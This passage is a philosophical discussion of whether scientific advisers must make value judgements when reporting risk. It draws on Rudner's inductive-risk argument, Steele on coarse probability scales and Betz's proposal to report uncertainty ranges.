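Some philosophers think an expert can't keep her values out of her report. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

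Rudner argued that even an adviser who only states a probability and leaves the decision to the regulator has to accept a hypothesis, because "the probability is 2%" is itself a hypothesis, which she accepts on imperfect evidence. Katie Steele (2012) added that advisers usually have to translate their beliefs into a cruder scale. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. An expert who wavers between 0.5% and 2% must consider whether it would be worse to wrongly alarm people or to wrongly reassure them when she chooses a phrase.

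Gregor Betz (2013) replied that the adviser can report the uncertainty instead. She can say that the probability is between 0.5% and 2%, or that it is 0.5% on one assumption and 2% on another. A cautious enough statement will be beyond reasonable doubt, so she won't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

This works well for the regulator, since both figures are below his 5% threshold. If the range were 0.5–8%, he would have to decide how to treat it, as he should. But the adviser still has to choose how wide a range to give, and a range wide enough to be beyond doubt may be too wide to be useful. Betz's advice reduces the number of value judgements she has to make, but probably doesn't remove them all.

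Even if Rudner and Steele are right, their argument doesn't excuse the adviser's "5%". She may need to decide how much evidence to demand before she calls a risk high, but she can set that standard before she sees which answer would help her cause, and tell the regulator what it is. One check is whether she would round a figure the same way if rounding it made the regulator less likely to act. Fauci fails a similar check because, by his own account, his figure for the same disease depended on the polls.
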